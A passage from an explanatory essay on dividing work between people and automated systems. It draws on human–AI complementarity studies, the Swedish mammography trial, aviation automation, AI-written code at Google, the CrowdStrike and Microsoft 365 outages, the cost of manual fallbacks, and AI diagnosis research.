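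Dekker and Woods want designers to stop asking whether a person or a machine should do each task and ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" Their criticism is sound, but a designer still has to decide which tasks the software will perform. It makes sense to treat that decision as a first guess, then check how it has changed the dispatcher's job.

### Four functions instead of one

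*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

A woman with type 1 diabetes needs insulin to control her blood sugar. Too little will damage her organs over the years, and too much can knock her unconscious within hours.

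- **Gathering information:** She can prick her finger and test the blood, or wear a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes.
- **Analysing it:** She can look at the readings and guess where her blood sugar is heading, or a program can predict it.
- **Deciding:** She can work out a dose herself, approve one that a program suggests, or let the program choose.
- **Acting:** She can inject the insulin, or a pump can deliver it.

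There are many levels between manual and automatic control, especially for decisions. A program can offer its user several options or only one. It can wait for the user's approval, give them a short time to object, or act first and tell them afterwards. At the highest level, it acts without telling them anything.

Many current insulin pumps measure blood sugar, predict its course and adjust the background dose automatically, but they rely on the wearer to enter meals because no sensor can detect that she is about to eat. Some earlier pumps could automatically stop insulin when blood sugar was falling, but could not automatically increase it. That was a sensible place to begin, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a needless dose.

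Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each choice mainly by its effect on the person: how hard she has to work, how well she understands what is going on, whether she becomes complacent and whether she loses skill. They would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. An automatic pump spares its wearer a lot of arithmetic, but she may be slower to notice a blocked tube and out of practice at working out doses when the pump breaks.

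The model also has critics. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In a control room, for example, several people make decisions together, and they often discover what information they need only during that process. De Winter and Dodou add that researchers have tested many of the more detailed methods only in laboratories. The four functions work well as a checklist of what could be automated, but a designer can't use them to determine whether a particular combination of person and machine will outperform either alone.

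### Are two better than one?

Complementarity, where a person and a machine together outperform either one alone, is less common than many people expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and machines working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 on a standard scale called Hedges' *g*, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07. This puts the average combination at roughly the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

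The results behind this average differed widely between types of task. Combining people and machines reduced performance when people had to make a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. Combinations did significantly better when people had to create something, such as a piece of writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain on them was small enough to be due to chance.

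Adding the AI helped when people were better at the task on their own, but adding people hurt when the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone correctly identified 81% of birds in photographs, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to ignore advice about it.

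The test is demanding because a person and an AI together must outperform whichever of them does better alone. The combinations usually did better than people alone, which is a benefit to a hospital that doesn't intend to let AI work unsupervised. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and nearly all of them left the final decision to a person.

Researchers have since had more success combining answers differently. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases found that mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. The researchers combined separate diagnoses by formula, so no doctor could be swayed by a model's answer. Real patients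 are harder to diagnose than written cases, and few clinics can afford several doctors per patient.

### When a pair beats both its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when complementarity occurs. Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the machine's, and then gives a final answer, and that she never changes a diagnosis the machine agrees with.

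Her final answer can then differ from the machine's only when she overrules it. The pair therefore beats the machine only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrules it, which is the same break-even test that applies to a reviewer. The pair beats the doctor only if the machine is right more often than wrong when she gives way to it. The pair beats both its members if both conditions hold, and not otherwise.

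Even a very accurate doctor and a very accurate machine will do no better together than either would alone if they make the same mistakes, or if the doctor can't tell which of them is wrong.

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven earlier studies of clinicians. The last two columns show the number of cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the machine gave a different one.

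| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
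| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians working with AI did better than either alone in only three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI, which matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. The largest gain came from the smallest study, in which seven orthopaedists looked at 12 X-rays, so it may not replicate. Five of the seven studies also used simulated AI.

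Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that clinicians' reluctance to accept correct advice was a bigger problem than deference to the machine. In the knee study, radiologists rejected the AI's correct answer 238 times and gave up a correct answer of their own 21 times. In each of the other three failures, clinicians also made the first mistake more than five times as often as the second.

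The order of events may be partly to blame, because all seven studies made clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and people who have just committed themselves may be reluctant to back down. Yet having clinicians commit first is also one of the more promising ways to reduce automation bias. None of the seven comparisons included clinicians who saw the AI's answer first, so they don't measure how much the order mattered.

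### Sorting mammograms

Swedish breast screening offers the best evidence that a well-chosen division of work can succeed outside the laboratory. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden, an AI system scored each woman's images for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the riskiest. The system also marked suspicious areas for them (Jampel, 2025, *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*).

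The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. In interim results covering 80,000 women, radiologists also did far fewer readings with AI, 46,345 compared with 83,231, according to Health Imaging's *AI reduces radiologists' mammography screen-reading workload by 44%*.

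Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have caused trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%.

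Screening caught 80.5% of cancers of both kinds with AI and 73.8% without. In each group, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so the false alarm rate was no higher with AI.

The Swedish system was much more accurate than the fictional one that misled radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. It also couldn't clear anyone by itself, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The trial didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the machine. It also doesn't show how well they will read mammograms in ten years, after doing far fewer readings.

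AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes another Swedish study, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. AI with one radiologist and AI alone both did about as well as two radiologists. A clinic that wants to keep the radiologist may therefore need a reason other than average accuracy, such as catching the machine's unusual mistakes. Several Swedish and Danish programmes have already adopted AI, mostly because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

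### The pilot flies and the machine pulls up

In a fighter aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance, the pilot does the routine flying and the machine handles the emergency. Bainbridge warned about the opposite arrangement, in which operators watch a machine for years and then have to take over when it fails.

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The system constantly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the ground. If a crash is a second or two from becoming unavoidable, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the desert until the system pulled it out. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

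An unconscious pilot can't approve a suggestion, so the crash-avoidance system has to act on its own. Its designers ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. If it took over the controls during ordinary low flying, annoyed pilots would switch it off. So it waits until the last moment, and acts almost only when the pilot has plainly failed to. Pilots can still override it, and they keep their flying skills because they do nearly all the flying.

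The same division can be deadly if the machine steps in at the wrong time. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crews could not recover, and 346 people died. Pilots could switch MCAS off, but they first had to work out what was happening, and before the first crash Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. A machine that intervenes should not rely on one sensor, and its operators need to know that it exists and how to stop it.

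### Writing software at Google DeepMind

Programmers now leave most of the typing to AI but still direct much of the work. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Google DeepMind's internal figures are even higher, but people still do much of the work. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was completing 91.3% of code changes there by September 2026. Yet only 11.9% of requests to merge a change into the shared code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

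The 88% figure is a rough measure because it shows how often people took part but gives little indication of how much they contributed. A programmer who typed three short instructions and one who rewrote half the code would both count towards it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish. Huxiu points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole job can get when only part of it speeds up. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a new model. Even if AI made that part instant, the other 70% would remain, so development would be only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7).

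The balance may already be changing. In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He and the October report could both be right if AI is helping a great deal but the remaining problems are getting harder.

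Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses levels of seniority to describe the work that people at such companies might hand over next. A junior employee fixes a button that someone has reported as broken. A more experienced one finds out why a network is slow, using an approach she designs herself. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. A company can still easily check the result when it delegates the first kind of task, but delegating the last lets the machine choose the company's goals.

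### Rules for dividing the work

A person whose job is to catch a machine's mistakes should usually answer before seeing the machine's answer. But the clinical studies suggest that she shouldn't always be the one to settle disagreements, because she may defend her first answer. A second person could settle them, or the organisation could combine the two answers by formula. When the machine is there to save time, as in mammogram screening, it generally has to go first.

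Whether a person or a machine can overrule the other should depend on which mistake is worse. If one outcome is clearly safer, both can have the power to choose it. An insulin pump, for example, can stop a dose that its wearer would have let run. But an employer choosing between two applicants has no safer option, since favouring one means rejecting the other. The employer has to find out whether a person or a machine makes fewer mistakes in choosing.

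Having a person review only the cases where a machine is least confident can do more good than having her check them all. Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and refers the 100 with the lowest confidence scores to a reviewer. If those 100 include 40 of the machine's 50 errors, and the reviewer gets 80 of the 100 right, total errors fall from 50 to 30. The reviewer also has good reason to pay attention, because the machine is wrong in four out of ten of the cases she sees.

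But she never sees the ten errors that the machine made with high confidence, so an organisation should also send her a random sample of the easy cases. The sample would also give her some ordinary work, which beginners especially need, because nobody learns a job well from only its hardest cases.

Whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. A radiologist who reads a mammogram alone can reasonably answer for what she saw in it, but not for which cases the AI didn't send to a second reader, because the screening programme chose the system and set the threshold. A programmer who approves a code change should have had time to understand it, and if her manager expects her to approve 50 a day, the manager should answer for the errors she misses.

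Any division of work also needs regular review. At Google, AI's share of new code tripled in under two years, so a sensible arrangement from 2024 would already be out of date. An organisation should review the division whenever it changes the machine or the kind of cases it handles, and at fixed intervals in between, because people's habits drift even when the software stays the same. Campagner and colleagues recommend tracking how often people and the machine disagree and how often each corrects the other. If people now rarely disagree with the machine, it may have improved, or they may have stopped checking its work.

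To decide how to divide the work, the organisation needs to know how well people and the machine each do alone. It will have to keep giving some people cases to work on without help, and on those cases it will lose whatever the machine adds. For mammograms that could mean missed cancers, so it would be safer to use old images whose diagnoses are already known. The exercise takes staff time, but it also gives people practice working unaided.

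## What does it take to carry on when the machine fails?

On 19 July 2024, organisations around the world had to work without many of their computers, with no time to prepare. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Microsoft said the crashes did a great deal of harm because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*).

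### Why some recovered faster

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch. One part of Falcon was designed to use 21 pieces of information about certain events, but another part supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier update accepted any value for the 21st. The update of 19 July was the first to check it, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the fault because they also accepted any value. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

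CrowdStrike corrected the update within 80 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction. Someone had to go to each of these machines, start it in a restricted mode and delete a file. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

During the CrowdStrike outage, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed briefly. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Failed services included patient records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% were out for more than two days. The researchers scanned the hospitals' systems over the internet, so they could not see how well staff managed without them or whether any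 patients came to harm.

Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that, among airlines that used Falcon, American had largely recovered by that evening, while United took three days and Delta five. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Some of its backup systems also ran on Windows, so the same fault could stop both the main system and its replacement. Delta also lost the program that tracks its crews and could not restart its schedule without knowing where they were.

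Microsoft blamed Delta for failing to modernise its systems, and Delta blamed CrowdStrike. Luck may also have played a part, since an experienced person on the night shift would have handled the failure better than a newcomer. American Airlines' chief executive said his airline acts early to avoid losing track of its aircraft and crews, but he gave few details.

Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights during its outage (Fortune, 2024). They were not necessarily better prepared for failures in general. In December 2022, Southwest's own crew-scheduling system could not cope with a winter storm, and the airline cancelled almost 17,000 flights.

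ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, kept working on the day about 60% of its 14,500 devices crashed, as its staff describe in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025). Restarting fixed most of the devices, and technicians repaired 729 by hand. Mobile phones that the group had recently issued helped nurses keep giving out medicines. Specialists who already knew the wards called every unit manager and put sticky notes on broken computers that had been reported, so nobody would report them twice.

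The group was also lucky that the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using patient records, because some of the servers that deliver those records were idle and were unaffected. The group responded slowly at first. Staff noticed crashes at 1:30 a.m. but did not alert the executive on call until 3:40.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft, a much larger supplier, disrupted email, Teams, the Copilot AI assistant and other parts of Microsoft 365. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries, and *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it lasted more than 24 hours.

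Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct email traffic. The defect did no harm until three things happened together: maintenance reduced the number of available servers, Microsoft moved Teams traffic onto the email servers, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Microsoft says its system could normally have handled all three at once. With the defect, however, servers stopped responding and the system automatically redistributed their traffic, resulting in what Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) calls a cascading failure.

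Many public services lost email but kept doing their main work. First responders around Phoenix still went out on emergency calls (Caffrey, *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue*, 2026). The UK Supreme Court could not receive email, but its online portal worked normally (ABC News, *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026). Schools had more trouble because the outage cut off some of their communication channels (Education Week, *Microsoft Outage Shows Risks of Relying on a Single Tech Provider*, 2026).

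The outage also disrupted some services for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A company that kept Claude as a backup for Copilot might have had trouble with both on the same day, and might not have known beforehand that a fault at Microsoft could affect Claude.

### Planning for a day without the software

A delivery firm that depends on its routing software should start planning for an outage by listing the work that cannot wait, such as delivering medicine to care homes.

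The firm then has to decide how long each essential task can stop. If the care homes keep a day's supply of medicine, the firm might set a limit of 12 hours. The limit should depend on when customers would come to harm, even if the firm's technicians think they could never meet it. British financial firms must similarly identify their "important business services" and set a limit, usually in hours or days, on how long each can be disrupted, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024). Lewis Silkin (2024), another law firm, explains that they had until 31 March 2025 to test whether they could stay within those limits and to pay for any necessary improvements.

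Next, the firm should find out what each essential task relies on, including its suppliers' own suppliers. The routing software, the drivers' messaging app and the office telephones may all use the same cloud company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms coped with the 2024 outage. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports that firms with a detailed map of their suppliers understood more quickly how the failure would affect them. Some of the firms that failed were themselves suppliers to other financial firms, which spread the disruption.

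The firm also needs a way of working that does not rely on the same things as the machine. It could print the next day's addresses and delivery times every evening and keep paper maps in the vans. Similarly, shoppers can use cash when card payments fail. FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos* reports that withdrawals from British cash machines rose sharply on the morning of the outage. But people who wait until an outage to get cash are relying on the cash machines to work.

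Finally, the firm should rehearse by making one morning's deliveries from the printed list. The drivers may find that the list leaves out the codes for locked gates, or that only one person knows how to load a van without the software. The FCA found that firms benefited from having tested severe failures, including some that stopped several services at once. It also recommends keeping contact details offline, so that staff can still reach them if the server crashes. The FCA gives no figures for how much faster the well-prepared firms recovered, and as a regulator it has an interest in showing that its rules work.

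### What the EU requires of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made much of this planning compulsory for banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. A firm must identify its critical functions, work out what would happen if they stopped, and set targets for how quickly to restore them. It must test its continuity plans at least once a year, and the tests must include switching to backup systems. The smallest firms have lighter duties.

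DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, they must plan how they would leave a supplier and consider whether they rely too heavily on one company. But each firm can examine only its own contracts, and every bank might sensibly choose the same cloud company, leaving the whole financial system exposed to one fault. European regulators therefore collect the registers and look for suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they now supervise all 19 directly.

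The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does not require firms to be able to work by hand. This makes sense for card payments, which are too numerous for clerks to process on paper. But a bank could comply fully and still employ nobody who can assess a loan without a computer. It is too early to tell whether DORA has made outages shorter.

### Keeping skills in use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants pilots to fly by hand more often. In January 2013 it published a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots do so on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, such as when the workload is low. The alert is only advice, but since 2019 the FAA has required airline pilots to practise several kinds of manual flying in a simulator, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

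It is hard to tell whether pilots follow the advice to fly by hand. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA could not say how often airline pilots did so. An airline can include hand flying in its manual but set schedules or fuel targets that discourage it.

The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars around 2000, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy brought back basic lessons in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could jam or hack satellite signals. A navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is good enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour.

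Restoring the skill was easier because other people had kept it. The US Merchant Marine Academy, for example, had never stopped teaching it. The Naval Academy's first new course included only about three hours of lessons, enough to introduce midshipmen to the method, but they would need to practise at sea to become good at it.

Hospitals practise for computer failures by running a ward for a few hours without using its computers. Nurses record medicines on paper, someone carries test results from the laboratory, and staff enter everything into the computer afterwards. The last step matters because if nobody enters a dose, another nurse could give it again.

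A written procedure is not enough, because staff may not follow it. Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 reports of safety problems while American hospitals' electronic records were down. In 46% of the reports, staff either had no procedure for working without the records or did not follow it. These reports can't show how often staff followed a procedure successfully, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

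The best evidence that practice works comes from studies of individual skills. Oermann and colleagues (2011) ran a randomised trial with 606 nursing students, some of whom practised resuscitation on a dummy for six minutes a month. Over a year, these students kept up their skills, while those who did not practise became worse at pressing the chest deeply enough. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

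There is much less evidence about whole organisations. Dennis and colleagues recommend regular exercises, but they describe only one hospital group on one day. To find out how much exercises help, researchers could randomly assign some wards to hold them every few months, then compare those wards' errors and delays with the other wards' in the next surprise test.

### How many people would it take?

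Suppose a service uses a machine to handle 1,000 cases a day, of which 300 are too urgent to wait for a repair, and a worker in good practice can handle eight cases a day without the machine. The service then needs 38 people during an outage (300 ÷ 8 = 37.5). If lack of practice has halved their speed to four cases a day, it needs 75.

| | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per worker per day | 8 | 4 |
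| Workers needed for 300 cases | 38 | 75 |
| Trained workers needed if one in five is away | 48 | 94 |
| Urgent cases 40 workers could handle | All 300 | 160 |

The last row is the most worrying, because a service that has automated most of its work may have only 40 suitable people left. If they are out of practice, 140 urgent cases will go unhandled on the first day. Hiring people that morning wouldn't solve this, since new workers would be even slower.

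The other 700 cases still have to be dealt with. After a three-day outage, 2,100 would be waiting. If the machine can handle 1,200 cases a day once it is working again, it will need more than ten days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new cases. A plan should therefore include time to catch up, and the service may have to shorten the longest interruption it will accept.

### Are fallbacks worth the money?

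Keeping a manual fallback may well cost more than it saves. An organisation pays every year for staff to practise working without the machine, even though a serious outage may never come. Staff who work unaided also handle fewer cases and make mistakes that the machine would have avoided. The money might do more good spent on preventing failures.

Suppose 38 people in the illustrative service each work unaided for one day a month. That adds up to 456 working days a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. At $60,000 per job, practice costs at most $120,000 a year, and the true figure is lower because staff still complete eight cases on each practice day. If the machine fails for one day every two years, the service spends up to $240,000 on practice for each outage, or $800 per urgent case. That is reasonable for getting insulin to someone who has run out, but far too much for issuing a parking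 permit, which can wait a day.

The calculation assumes that the 38 people already work there and normally do something else. If the service employed them only as a reserve, it would spend about $2.3 million a year, or more than $15,000 per urgent case. Very few services could justify that. A fallback is much cheaper when staff use the same skills in their ordinary work, as a radiologist does when she reads some scans without AI.

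Published figures for the cost of outages are a poor guide for a small organisation. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour. That average covers only serious outages. New Relic also sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it benefits when customers fear outages. Haranas also cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators said their most recent major outage had cost more than $100,000.

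A company may also spend too little on fallbacks because much of the harm from its failures falls on other people. Delta estimated that its cancellations disrupted 1.3 million customers, and it probably didn't compensate them for every missed wedding or lost day's work. This is a good reason to require fallbacks by law in finance, transport and health care, but a weak one for applying the same rules to a firm whose customers can easily go elsewhere for a day.

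### When a second machine is better

Some work is too fast or too large for a human fallback. Nobody could take over from a computer that makes thousands of trades a second, and a bank that processes millions of payments a day could not handle even a tenth of them by hand. For work of this kind, a second machine is usually the better fallback, as long as the same fault is unlikely to stop both machines. A second machine also does not get tired or distracted, as Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*.

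If two machines are each down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time about 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of the first machine's downtime comes from something that also stops the second, such as an outage of a shared login service, both will be down at least 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year.

Buying from two suppliers reduces this problem but may not remove it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, probably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two AI models trained on much of the same text could also share mistakes. An organisation should therefore test both machines on the same difficult cases, as well as checking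 that they use different suppliers, networks and power sources.

The equipment that restores service can fail too. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres. According to Haranas, a misconfigured controller then contributed to an outage of about six hours. A company with a backup machine should regularly switch to it and run real work on it, because a machine left idle for two years may lack recent data or no longer work with the company's other systems.

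People are the better fallback when urgent cases are few and varied and somebody has time to think about them. Wood and Rebera argue that people can respond to a situation in ways that no one could write down as rules. They infer that machines lack this ability, since designers would otherwise have programmed it. The inference is weak because language models learn from examples and already do many things that nobody has written down as rules. A more practical reason to prefer people in such cases is that a nurse can telephone a patient's family or walk to the pharmacy when the network is down, while a second computer program may need the same network to work.

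## Can shared control last as machines improve?

The practical reasons for keeping a person involved in a decision mostly depend on the machine making mistakes that a person can catch or repair. As machines improve, a hospital or a government will get less from human involvement while paying as much for it as before, and someone will eventually suggest cutting it to save money.

### The case for full reliance

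Supporters of full reliance can point out that someone who reviews a very accurate machine may introduce more errors than she corrects. In a hospital, some patients may die because of those errors, and the review also costs money. To maintain their diagnostic skills, doctors must either diagnose some patients without a better machine, which means worse care for those patients, or practice on old cases, which takes time away from patients.

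A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis doesn't help people who have no doctor. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) reports that Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, calls the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in providing care. Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic may have only a relative's guess as an alternative to an unsupervised machine.

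People already rely completely on some machines without regret. Operators once drove passenger lifts by hand and had to stop them level with each floor. Hardly anyone has that skill now, and few passengers would feel safer with a skilled operator on board. But a lift that breaks down usually stops, and other people can take the stairs until an engineer arrives. When a machine is treating a sick patient, stopping is often no safer than continuing, so a hospital needs much better evidence than a landlord does before it gives up the human operator.

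### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed difficult cases far more accurately than general doctors did. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In each one, a doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis.

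A language model with the full case file answers the questions and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it out of five. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning the patient would have received much the same treatment. Doctors who checked 508 of the first model's answers found problems with only eight. When doctors scored a sample of diagnoses themselves, they mostly agreed with the second model.

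MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system got 80% right and the doctors 47%. In the 2025 version, one setting of the system ordered about $2,400 of care per case, compared with almost $3,000 for the doctors, though both figures are estimates based on one American health system's prices.

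The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they worked alone, without the specialists or teams to whom hospitals normally send such cases. The simulated patient also answered in clear clinical language, which a frightened person with a fever may not do. Every journal case involved a disease, so those cases can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

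Other research on AI diagnosis also favours the machines, with some exceptions. An earlier *Science* study found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors on several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) still advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider before reaching it. That list would help a doctor check a model's conclusion.

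These weaknesses may not last. Сизов reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying language models and that Microsoft's panel added a further gain, so the system should improve as the models do.

The study also compared the system alone with doctors alone. A hospital considering full reliance needs to know whether the system does better alone than with a doctor reviewing its answers. At 83% accuracy, the system would get 170 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who wrongly changed 5% of its correct answers would add about 42 errors, so she would have to correct roughly a quarter of the 170 to break even. A general doctor who solves 36% of such cases might not manage that, but a team of specialists might. The results are a strong reason not to leave hard cases to a generalist working alone, but a much weaker reason to remove doctors altogether.

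### What happened to chess teams

Chess shows how a partnership between people and machines can fade. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers kept both players from making tactical mistakes, and much of Kasparov's advantage had come from avoiding them.

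In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had machines. They were unusually good at getting their programs to analyze the important positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong machine, or even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

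Teams of people and chess programs stayed ahead of programs playing alone for perhaps ten years or more after the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Programs of that period had weaknesses that players could recognise, such as poor long-term planning, so people knew when to overrule them. Programmers then removed most of these weaknesses. In 2017 a program playing without human help won a large online tournament that was also open to teams.

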